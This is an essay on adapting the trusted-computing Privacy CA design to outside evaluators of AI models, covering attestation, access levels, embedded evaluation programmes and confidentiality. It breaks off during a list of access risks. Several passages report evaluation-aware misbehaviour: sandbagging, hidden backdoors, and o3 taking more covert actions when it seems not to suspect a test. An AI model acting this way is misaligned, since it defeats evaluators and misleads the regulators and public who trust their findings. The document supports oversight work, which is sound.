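# The Privacy CA as a model for AI evaluators that must see model internals

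## Background: certificates, attestation and the inspection of AI models

A Privacy CA (privacy certification authority) is a third party from the early years of trusted computing, an industry effort to let a computer prove to outsiders what it is and what software it runs. Manufacturers built a security chip with a permanent identity into each computer. The Privacy CA looked at that identity, checked that it belonged to a genuine chip, and issued a certificate that left the identity out. A website could then rely on the certificate without learning which computer it was dealing with.

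Outside evaluators of AI models face much the same problem. To find out whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator may have to examine its internals, which are what the developer most wants to keep from its rivals. Regulators and customers then have to trust the evaluator's findings without seeing what the evaluator saw.

Few people in the field think it wise to publish everything, although doing so would remove the need for a go-between. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, while outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training,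 is commercially sensitive.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Trusted computing relies on pairs of numbers called keys. The owner generates both together, keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The two are mathematically related, but computing the private key from the public key should be impractical.

A digital signature is a number that the owner of a private key computes from that key and a message. Anyone who has the matching public key can check it. In RSA, the scheme that the early security chips used, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. To sign a message m (itself a number), the owner computes s = mᵈ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The checker computes sᵉ mod n and checks that the result is m. For example, suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the message is 4. The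 signature is 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The checker raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to 5 after it was signed, the check would have failed. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

Most messages are far too long for this arithmetic, so signers sign a hash instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and finding two files with the same hash should be infeasible. A developer could hash a model file of several hundred gigabytes and publish the resulting 64 characters without revealing the model. An evaluator who includes that hash in a signed statement about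 the model ties the statement to one exact version. Signatures alone do not show whether customers are using that version.

A valid signature also does not show who made it, only that the signer held a particular private key. The signer can be identified with a certificate, which is a signed statement about a key or its holder, for instance that a certain public key belongs to a certain bank. The body that signs the certificate is called a certificate authority. Web browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept, so users do not need to know every bank's key. If a private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, telling everyone to stop accepting it.

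Certificates can cover things other than names. A Privacy CA, for example, certified that a key came from a genuine chip. An evaluation certificate would be an evaluator's signed statement that a particular version of a model passed a stated test. The verifier would be whoever relies on the certificate, whether a regulator, a customer or a member of the public.

### Attestation, the TPM and the enclave

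Attestation uses the same tools to let a device prove to an outsider, with a signed statement, what it is or what software it runs. In a typical design, each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it, and the hardware stores the hashes as the computer boots. The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number, which the hardware signs along with the stored hashes. The outsider then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software they already trust. The random number stops a machine that has been tampered with from replaying an answer it recorded before the tampering. This process establishes which software is running, but not whether that software is any good.

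The signing key must be stored where the computer's owner cannot extract it, because an owner who had the key could sign false statements. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that holds keys and signs attestations. Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key. If the TPM used this key directly, every verifier would see the same key and anyone could link all of a user's transactions, as Camenisch (2007) explains in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*. The TPM therefore creates a second key, the attestation identity key, and presents that to verifiers instead. Verifiers then need a reason to believe that the new key came from a real TPM, and the Privacy CA was the first solution the industry adopted.

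An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read and whose software outsiders can check by attestation. Two parties who distrust each other can both inspect a program, confirm by its hash that the enclave is running exactly that program, and then send it encrypted data that only the program can open. For example, a developer might supply a model and an evaluator might supply secret test questions, and the program would output only the results they had agreed to release. Both would still have to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have broken enclaves before.

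### Model internals and the three levels of access

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The architecture determines how the model combines the weights, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes intermediate values called activations. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Developers use them in training, and attackers use them to search for weaknesses. The weights, architecture, activations and gradients together are the model internals. An ordinary user sees only the model's answers. Anyone who obtained the weights and the architecture could run the model without its developer.

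*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access evaluators might have into three levels.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The evaluator may also get to test special versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" version, which has not gone through the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If this version responds to such requests with competent instructions, the public version's refusals were hiding a real capability, and if it responds poorly, the capability may be missing. But no number of prompts covers everything a user might type, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden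 behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. It also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to measure rare behaviour directly. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only sample will need about 10,000 tries to see it once, and many more to estimate its frequency well. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate that frequency in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces.

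White-box access means an evaluator has full access to a model's activations, gradients and the scores behind each output, and can retrain the model towards any goal it chooses. The evaluator can train a probe, a small detector that reads activations, to look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A sandbagging model may look exactly like a weak one to an evaluator who sees only its answers.

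An evaluator can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can provide many of the same tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or can have the evaluators work on its premises. The boundaries between access levels also vary between papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) builds on the same scheme but places raw chains of thought in the grey-box level, whereas Charnock and colleagues place them in the black-box level. A contract that promises "grey-box access" should therefore list what that includes, since the term alone leaves room for dispute.

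Evaluators also need documents about the model and time to work on it, which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate from depth of access. Time has often been short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less.

### Who evaluates frontier models, and what they receive

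Three kinds of organisation test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

Governments have their own institutes. Hurel and colleagues counted 30 models assessed by Britain's AI Security Institute between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. More recently, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a Commerce Department body with a similar role, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Much of this testing depends on the companies' consent. An American order asks developers to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the testing framework is voluntary. CBS News' *White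 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports in September that the two companies might not give the AI Security Institute their latest models to test.

Among the non-profits, METR is known for measuring how far models can carry out long tasks on their own, and Transluce studies how models behave. The independent group Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The commercial firms include Irregular, which tests for hacking ability, Goodfire, which analyses model internals, and large contractors such as Accenture and Booz Allen. There is no agreement on which of them the public should trust. Curi (2026) found in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials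 and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. The question is somewhat urgent. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies had agreed to hire outside evaluators by the end of the month.

Until recently most of these groups had little access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Outsiders who got access before a release often tested only the final version, shortly before it came out, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI offered some of its testers more access than that. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early versions of models, versions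 with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, direct access to chains of thought. In return the testers signed non-disclosure agreements and let the company review and approve what they published.

Evaluators gained wider access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it raw chains of thought and a good deal of non-public information. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with a programme that places staff from four organisations inside the company, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages of OpenAI's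 and Apollo's announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards | Six staff for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
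| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts, monitoring records | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

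Goodfire's entry is notable for the study of model internals because, as recently as January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. However, Goodfire's work is chiefly a service to OpenAI, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, so it is not really an inspection on the public's behalf. The other three also have limited access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

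Under the published terms, these arrangements protect secrets through contracts, approved staff, company premises and the developer's right to ask for redactions, with little use of cryptography. The Privacy CA is a worked example of a more formal arrangement, though it is far from obvious that it fits AI evaluation. It only had to look up a key in a list of valid ones, while an evaluator runs experiments for weeks and then makes a judgement. Camenisch also describes two faults in the Privacy CA. It had to take part in every transaction, and it could identify a user by pooling its records with the verifier's.

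Anyone who has to set up or judge an AI evaluator needs to know how much of the Privacy CA design carries over, including its faults and the fixes that cryptographers proposed for them. The first decision is who may learn what about the model. The next is how evaluators can inspect the model without being able to take it away, and how they can certify the result without telling verifiers more than they need to know. The evaluator also has to be available when developers and verifiers need it, and something has to prevent it from colluding with the parties it is supposed to keep apart.

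## How the Privacy CA worked and where it was weak

The Privacy CA is easiest to understand as a way to avoid the failures of two fairly obvious designs for letting a website confirm that it is dealing with a genuine TPM.

### Two simpler designs

If each TPM sent its endorsement key to everyone it dealt with, its owner's transactions would be linkable. For example, if someone used the same laptop to buy medicine from one company and apply for insurance from another, the two companies could compare keys and discover that they share a customer.

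The other option is to put the same private key in every TPM, so that no website could tell one chip's signatures from another's. Camenisch, in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), argued that this would never work in practice. Once somebody extracts the key from a single chip and publishes it, any computer can pass as one with a genuine TPM. Verifiers could respond only by rejecting the key, which would shut out every honest owner.

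As a compromise, a batch of devices can share a key. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys (device-held keys that replace passwords), calls this basic or batch attestation. The website can identify the device's model but not the individual device, and a leaked key discredits one batch instead of all of them. A larger batch hides each device better, but more devices are discredited if someone breaks one chip.

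Android's experience suggests that this is a real problem. Phone makers used to load attestation private keys onto phones in the factory. Google's *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) explained that a leaked key had to be revoked, and that revoking it could greatly affect the people whose phones depended on it, because more and more services were relying on attestation.

The Privacy CA avoids the trade-off, because only one trusted party sees a chip's permanent key.

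### The protocol step by step

According to Dietrich's *Anonymous Client Authentication for Transport Layer Security*, the endorsement key can only decrypt, and only inside the TPM. The chip therefore cannot sign a new key with it, so the protocol uses encryption instead.

RSA encryption uses the same kind of key pair as RSA signatures. Anyone can encrypt a message m with the public key by computing c = mᵉ mod n, and the holder of the private key recovers m by computing cᵈ mod n. With the small key from the earlier example (n = 33, e = 3, d = 7), the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Decryption recovers the 4, because 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

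The Privacy CA begins with a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs, which in practice has to come from the manufacturers. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The TPM generates a new attestation identity key and keeps the private half inside the chip.
2. The computer sends the Privacy CA the public half, together with the TPM's public endorsement key.
3. The Privacy CA looks for the endorsement key in its list and refuses the request if the key is missing.
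4. If the key is there, the Privacy CA signs a certificate stating that the new key belongs to a genuine TPM. The certificate leaves out the endorsement key.
5. The Privacy CA encrypts the certificate so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can unlock it. The TPM does so only after checking that the new key is one of its own.
6. The computer passes the certificate to the website, and the TPM signs the website's random number with the new key. The website checks both signatures.

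The encryption in step 5 stops impostors. Suppose an attacker submits the public endorsement key of somebody else's laptop along with a key made in ordinary software. The Privacy CA would find the endorsement key on its list and issue a certificate, but the certificate would be encrypted so that only the laptop's TPM could unlock it. That TPM would not do so, because the key in the certificate was made outside it.

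At the end, the website has seen the attestation identity key and the Privacy CA's signature, but not the endorsement key. The Privacy CA has seen both keys, but it does not need to be told which website the user is visiting. A user can also get a new certificate for every transaction, so that a website cannot link two visits. Camenisch thought this protected users from verifiers better than the standard form of Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), the scheme meant to replace the Privacy CA.

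Some of this privacy depends on who contacts the Privacy CA. *A short introduction to TPMs* (mjg59, 2013) describes a version in which the website asks the Privacy CA whether a key is genuine. The Privacy CA would then learn which sites each chip was used for, which it doesn't learn when the user presents a certificate to the site. An AI evaluator faces the same choice. It could give the developer a certificate to show to others, or it could answer queries from verifiers and so learn who is asking.

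### Catching compromised chips

An attacker who extracts an endorsement key from a chip can imitate that chip in software. Camenisch gives two ways for the Privacy CA to detect this. If the extracted private key becomes public, the Privacy CA can compute the matching public key and remove it from the list. If the key stays hidden but many people use it, the Privacy CA will see an unusual number of requests from what looks like one chip and can refuse them.

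Camenisch left the limit on requests to the operator's judgement, and it is hard to set well. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a day. If 1,000 cheats share one extracted key and each makes one request a day, the Privacy CA will catch them. But it will also flag an honest user who wants a new certificate for each of 60 transactions in a day. And a cheat who extracts a key, shares it with no one and makes ten requests a day will look like an ordinary customer.

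A contributor to a 2002 mailing-list discussion, *Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA*, saw this problem early. (The TCPA was the industry alliance that preceded the Trusted Computing Group, which wrote the TPM specifications.) The contributor distinguished cases where an extracted key is published from a "local" crack, where an owner extracts a key and keeps it secret, and thought a local crack would be much harder to detect and to prove.

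Both checks work only because the Privacy CA sees the permanent key. Without it, the Privacy CA could not recognise a returning chip, so it could not count that chip's requests or strike it off. The privacy problem is difficult to fix mainly because the information that lets the Privacy CA catch cheats also lets it identify honest users.

### The faults

Camenisch's first complaint was that the Privacy CA had to take part in every transaction. An ordinary certificate authority signs fairly rarely and can keep its signing key on a machine with no network connection. The Privacy CA has to answer requests automatically at all hours, so a machine on the internet must be able to use its key. Yet verifiers need that key to be as safe as one kept offline.

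Anyone who stole the Privacy CA's key could certify any number of fake TPMs, and verifiers would accept them all. AARG!Anonymous (2002), in *TCPA not virtualizable during ownership change*, agreed with another mailing-list contributor that the key was a weakness that could break the whole system. Recovering from a theft also takes preparation. For the authorities that certify passkey devices today, W3C recommends that websites record which authority's certificate backed each user's key. If someone later compromises the authority, the websites can then remove or downgrade the keys registered after the date of the compromise.

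The next fault is that the Privacy CA and a verifier can unmask a machine by pooling their records. Both have seen its attestation identity key, so they can match their records and trace the key back to the endorsement key. Camenisch adds that they don't have to collude, since the verifier only needs to get the Privacy CA's records somehow. That could happen through a burglary or a careless employee.

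The Privacy CA could reduce this risk by keeping no records of the certificates it issues, but Dietrich points out that nobody could then trace a platform that commits fraud. The operator could still strike a compromised chip off the list and refuse it new certificates, but would not know which existing certificates to revoke. Dietrich also complains that the specification set no limit on how often a chip could reuse a certified key. A user who kept the same key for months would build up a traceable history even if nobody colluded.

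Verifiers have to trust the Privacy CA to certify only genuine TPMs. They can't check this themselves because the certificate omits the key they would need to look up. A careless or bribed authority could certify software posing as TPMs for years before anyone noticed.

Camenisch regarded these trust relationships as a more severe drawback than the need for constant availability, because it was not clear who would provide the service. I think this reasoning is sound. An operator can buy availability with more servers and better hardware for guarding keys, but it can't buy proof for users that it keeps their records private, or for verifiers that it turns impostors away. Users would also prefer an operator that keeps few records, while verifiers would prefer one that can trace a cheat. Whoever took the job would have to satisfy both groups and answer for any mistakes.

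These faults apply to AI evaluators to different degrees. An evaluator does not need to take part every time someone uses a model, so constant availability should matter less. But verifiers would again have to trust a finding without seeing its basis. The evaluator would also hold secrets that could do much more damage if leaked than a list of which chip used which key.

### What the formal proofs cover

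The industry published its specification for the Privacy CA protocol in 2003, and rigorous security proofs came only years later. Cryptographers first examined unforgeability, which here means that a TPM cannot obtain a certificate without the Privacy CA knowing which TPM it is. They found that the original protocol had this property only if every TPM was honest. With a corrupted chip in the system, an attack was easy. They therefore proposed a stronger version of the protocol, and later work proved that it had three properties:

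- **Unforgeability**, now in a form that allows for corrupted TPMs.
- **Anonymity**, which means that outsiders cannot identify a TPM from the certificates it uses.
- **Deniability**, which means that the Privacy CA cannot prove to anyone else that it dealt with a particular TPM.

Anonymity in this sense protects only against outsiders. The Privacy CA still knows which TPM asked for which certificate, so the proofs do not solve Camenisch's collusion problem. Deniability helps a little. A Privacy CA can still tell a verifier who the user is by handing over its records, but the records are not proof, because the Privacy CA could have made them up. This may help the user in court, but it helps much less against an advertiser who trusts the Privacy CA's word.

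An AI evaluator would want a different set of guarantees. It would certainly need unforgeability, so that nobody could obtain a certificate for a model the evaluator had not tested. Deniability could be harmful, because if a certified model later caused an accident, the public would want firm evidence of who had tested it and what they had found. Anonymity does not apply directly either, because a certificate is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which model it covers. The developer needs the certificate to keep the model's internals secret, but the model's name can usually be public.

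The proofs also hold only if the Privacy CA's list of valid chips is accurate and the operator follows its own rules. A proof about messages and keys can't establish either condition.

### Who ended up running it

Independent Privacy CAs seem never to have come into wide use. In 2013 mjg59 wrote that there were "no public and trusted PrivacyCAs yet" and thought this unsurprising given the liability involved. Such an authority would also attract attackers, since anyone who broke into it could both fake attestations and find out which sites a user had visited. Hardware was another obstacle, because many computers still had no TPM, and many TPMs had no certificate for their endorsement key, so a Privacy CA could not easily have checked that those TPMs were genuine.

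IAIK, an institute at Graz University of Technology, did release a Privacy CA, which it called a basic prototype. IAIK's set-up guide, *Trusted Computing for the Java(tm) Platform*, warned that its arrangement of certificates was for quick experiments and did not reflect a production system.

The Privacy CAs that found users belong to the companies that make the devices or their software. Google's ChromeOS, the operating system of Chromebook laptops, is the closest to the original. Source code from Chromium OS (2018), the open-source project behind it, names "the Google-operated Privacy CA" as the default. According to ChromeOS's *Attestation*, a technical guide, an enrolling laptop sends the Privacy CA four things:

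- the public half of its attestation identity key
- a record of its hardware identifier and of whether it started in normal or developer mode
- a signature on that record, made with the attestation identity key
- its endorsement certificate, encrypted so that only the Privacy CA can read it

The Privacy CA checks these and returns a certificate for the attestation identity key. So it vouches for the state of the laptop as well as the chip, which is more than the original design required.

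ChromeOS also adds a second stage. When an application needs a certificate, the TPM makes a new key, and the laptop asks the Privacy CA to certify it, presenting its attestation identity certificate as proof of enrolment. The attestation identity key therefore gives Google a lasting identifier for the laptop, while verifiers see the new key. Some requests also require information about their origin, so Google may learn more about how people use their certificates than the operator of the original Privacy CA had to. To protect the permanent identity, the software keeps only an encrypted copy of the endorsement data once it has finished with it, and nobody can decrypt that copy on the laptop. This protects users from other software on the machine, but not from Google.

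Android adopted a related design after its trouble with factory keys. Under the scheme Bires described, each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer uploads only the public half to Google. The phone later creates attestation keys and requests certificates for them from Google's servers. Each app receives a different key, and the certificates generally last up to two months. The phone keeps a supply of certified keys, so it does not need Google's servers for every transaction. Google made the scheme optional in Android 12 and mandatory in Android 13.

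Android's design document, *Remote Provisioning HAL*, divides the Privacy CA's work between two servers in an attempt to stop Google from identifying its own users. The phone picks a secret number and uses it to compute a message authentication code over its new public keys. This code is a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. The phone encrypts the secret number and its own identity for the first server. That server checks that the phone is genuine and passes the secret number to the second server, which uses it to check the tag and then certifies the keys. Neither server handles both the phone's identity and its new keys.

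Bires's conclusion that Google cannot trace attestation keys back to a particular phone holds only while the two servers keep their records apart. Both servers handle the secret number, so anyone who obtained logs containing it from both could match them up. The design document leaves preventing abuse to whoever builds the servers. Splitting the work is still an improvement, because a thief or a curious employee now needs access to two systems. But one company runs both, and outsiders cannot see whether it keeps them separate.

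Apple runs its own version of the Privacy CA, which issues a new certificate for each passkey that a user registers with attestation on certain Apple devices. The certificate includes a hash that covers the website's random challenge. This proves that the certificate is fresh, but it also means that Apple's authority must be online for each such registration, though not for later logins. W3C's WebAuthn standard calls this an "anonymization CA", a term added in 2020. *Abstracting the concept of Privacy CA/Attestation CA into Anonymization CA* (Tan, 2020) explained that device makers could then use the idea without referring to the Trusted Computing Group's definition. The standard still includes the original Privacy CA under the name "Attestation CA", and it is the only type of attestation that the TPM format supports. The latest version of the standard became official on 25 August 2026, according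 to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

### What it means that the vendor became the third party

One reason for this outcome was apparent in 2002. In another post in the thread *Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA*, a contributor discussed a proposal to let the same body certify the chips and issue the temporary certificates. Verifiers already had to trust the manufacturer, which could always certify a key that had never been inside a TPM. With an independent Privacy CA, they would have to trust a second organisation as well. The contributor noted, however, that combining the roles might require the manufacturer's most sensitive key to be online.

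Vendors also had a motive to do the work. Bires listed Google's own SafetyNet service, which tells apps whether a phone is trustworthy, among the services that relied on attestation. A company with such a service has a good reason to pay for an accurate Privacy CA, and no independent operator had an equivalent source of income.

A vendor-run authority, though, loses much of the privacy protection that a third party was meant to give users. When Google is both the Privacy CA and the verifier, it already holds both sets of records, which separate companies would have to collude to combine. Users had limited protection from their vendor anyway. Camenisch pointed out in 2007, writing about DAA, that corrupt software on a computer can always destroy its user's anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. The company that writes the operating system could do this no matter who ran the Privacy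 CA.

Verifiers become dependent on the vendor too. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* reports that Google introduced a new root certificate, at the top of Android's chain of trust, in February 2026. From 10 April, phones using the new scheme relied on it exclusively, so every organisation that checks Android attestations had to add it to its systems or reject genuine phones.

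The equivalent for AI would be developers certifying their own models. They already have the access, staff and money, so they could easily end up doing it if nobody else will pay. Vendor control was tolerable for chips because a chip maker is well placed to know whether a chip is genuine and gains little from vouching for fakes, which would make its certificates worthless. Those reasons do not hold for AI. A developer gains directly from a favourable result, and the result is a matter of judgement, so a regulator who accepted the developer's certificate would again be trusting a company to check its own work.

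The plan Stan reported, in which AI companies hire outside evaluators, formally avoids that outcome. Whether it does in practice depends on who can dismiss the evaluator, who pays if a certificate is wrong, and whether the evaluator could survive losing the client. The Trusted Computing Group specified its protocol in detail but left open who would run the service, so the vendors decided. Anyone setting up an AI evaluator should name the operator and secure its funding before putting much effort into the cryptography.

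## Deciding who may learn what

The designer of an evaluation body should begin by listing the secrets and the parties who might learn each one. For the Privacy CA, the list was short. The main secret was the link between a chip's endorsement key and its attestation identity keys, which only the Privacy CA needed to know. An AI evaluator must handle many more secrets, belonging to more than one party.

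### How far the roles match

In the natural mapping, the model corresponds to the TPM chip, its internals to the endorsement key, the evaluator to the Privacy CA, and the evaluation certificate to the certificate that the chip presented to websites.

The evaluator and its certificate fit these roles fairly well, since verifiers again have to trust a statement whose basis they can't see.

The comparison between the AI model and the chip is looser. A chip keeps one identity for life and should be impossible to copy, whereas a developer may produce dozens of versions of a model before releasing one, and anyone with the weights can copy them perfectly.

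The analogy is weakest when it compares a model's internals to the endorsement key. The Privacy CA saw only the public half of that key, and the private half never left the chip, so a thief who took all of the Privacy CA's records still could not have imitated a chip. An evaluator who receives the weights has the whole model, and so would anyone who stole them from the evaluator. To have the same protection against theft, an evaluator would need what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls "de facto white-box" access. The paper lists this as allowing every technique that full white-box access does, except copying the model's parameters.

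The analogy is weakest on what the go-between has to hide. The Privacy CA hides who is speaking. It checks one identifier, typically 256 bytes long, against a list, and any two honest operators with the same list will reach the same answer. An evaluator usually names the developer in public but has to hide the contents of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and two competent evaluators may disagree about what they find there.

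Android could divide the Privacy CA's work between two servers because each could hold one end of the link between two numbers. An evaluator's work can't be divided this way, because an evaluator has to understand the material it judges. A Privacy CA can also delete its records, but an evaluator's staff will remember a clever training method when they visit the next developer. Nobody needed to ask a Privacy CA for its reasoning, but verifiers have good reason to ask evaluators for the evidence behind a conclusion, since evaluators can disagree.

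### A table of secrets

The table below is a suggested starting point for an evaluator that tests unreleased models. Each entry gives the most that a party should learn by default.

| Secret | Developer under test | Rival developers | Evaluator | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything | Nothing | Can run and probe them, keeps no copy | Same as the evaluator, where the law allows | Hash of the tested version |
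| Architecture | Everything | Nothing | What the tests require | Details on request, in confidence | Nothing |
| Training methods | Everything | Nothing | What the question requires, for named staff only | Details on request, in confidence | A general description |
| Test questions | Nothing until the evaluator retires them | Nothing | Everything | A sample, in confidence | The type of test and a few examples |
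| Raw results | Failures, described without the exact questions | Nothing | Everything, for a fixed period | Details on request, in confidence | Totals |
| Conclusions | Everything, before publication | What the public sees | Everything | Everything, including redacted parts | Everything except marked redactions |

Raw results are the hardest row to fill in, because a test transcript contains secrets from both sides, namely the evaluator's question and the reasoning of the developer's model. Some transcripts would be dangerous for anyone to have, such as one in which a model without safeguards gives working instructions for a cyberattack. The evaluator therefore needs rules for both sharing and deleting transcripts, and it has to keep each transcript long enough to defend its conclusions if they are challenged.

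The developer's right to see the conclusions before publication is also open to dispute. It lets the developer correct mistakes and point out secrets, but it also lets the developer press for milder wording. The evaluator could limit this pressure by recording every change the developer requests.

### Leaks to a rival and leaks to the developer under test

The table has separate columns for the developer being tested and its rivals because a leak to the developer does a different kind of harm from a leak to a rival.

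If a model's secrets reach a rival, the developer loses its investment, and the rival may be able to build a dangerous model sooner. An evaluator that works for several companies is an obvious route for such a leak. When METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report on four competing developers, it learned how each used its models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This let METR compare the developers, but it also put four companies' secrets within reach of one small non-profit.

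If the developer being tested obtains the test questions, it harms everyone who relies on the result. Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions and a model fails 40 of them. A developer who obtained the questions could train the model to handle those 40. The model would then pass all 200 at the next test, but it might still fail about one in five new questions of the same kind. Casper and colleagues warned that developers who know about the tests can change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws.

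Developers have strong reasons to prevent leaks to their rivals, and will pay for contracts and security to do so. They have much less reason to keep the evaluator's questions from themselves, so the evaluator must insist on that protection. This is hard because evaluators often test a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to the developer's servers. Keeping the weights on those servers protects the model but exposes the questions, unless the developer can show that it doesn't record them.

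### How much evaluators need to see

Casper and colleagues made an early and detailed case that outside evaluators need more than a model's answers. They pointed out that companies often place filters around a model to block dangerous prompts and answers, so a tester who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter caught it. This matters because a thief who stole the weights would get the model without its filters. They also noted that a language model's explanation of its own decision tends not to match how it reached that decision, which limits what an evaluator can learn by asking.

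The usual scheme of black-, grey- and white-box access leaves out information about how a developer built and deployed a model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. "Outside-the-box" access covers this information. With it, an evaluator can trace a problem to its source and design better tests.

The argument for giving evaluators access to model internals has become stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages of its chain of thought that speculated about being in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved better when it thought someone was testing it, so an ordinary test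 would have underestimated the problem.

Evaluators can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it suspects it is being tested, but models do not always write such suspicions down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its activations found unspoken signs of the same suspicion in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should have access to activations and to any tool of this kind that the developer uses in its own tests.

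Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 experiment is still good evidence, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and measured what it did next. The figures from the probes are weaker evidence, since a probe may show that a model has registered the possibility of a test without showing that this affected its behaviour. The o3 experiment also required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which a developer could offer without exposing any weights.

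However, evaluators have learned a good deal without white-box access. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, using an API that showed the model's reasoning. This lends some support to a claim Google made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues had called that claim unsubstantiated.

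That assessment depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to tell METR. An evaluator can catch contradictions in a developer's answers, but a consistent false answer is much harder to detect. Anthropic also had a chance to edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

The right depth of access depends on what the certificate is meant to establish. Benchmarks and interviews may be enough to show roughly how capable a model is, especially if the developer has no reason to understate it. To certify that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, an evaluator must at least be able to change its reasoning, and probably also read its activations. A certificate should state what access the evaluator had, so that verifiers don't read too much into a pass.

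### Seven ways that access can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues, in their May 2026 study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, sort the dangers of giving evaluators access into seven categories:

- Model theft: an attacker gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
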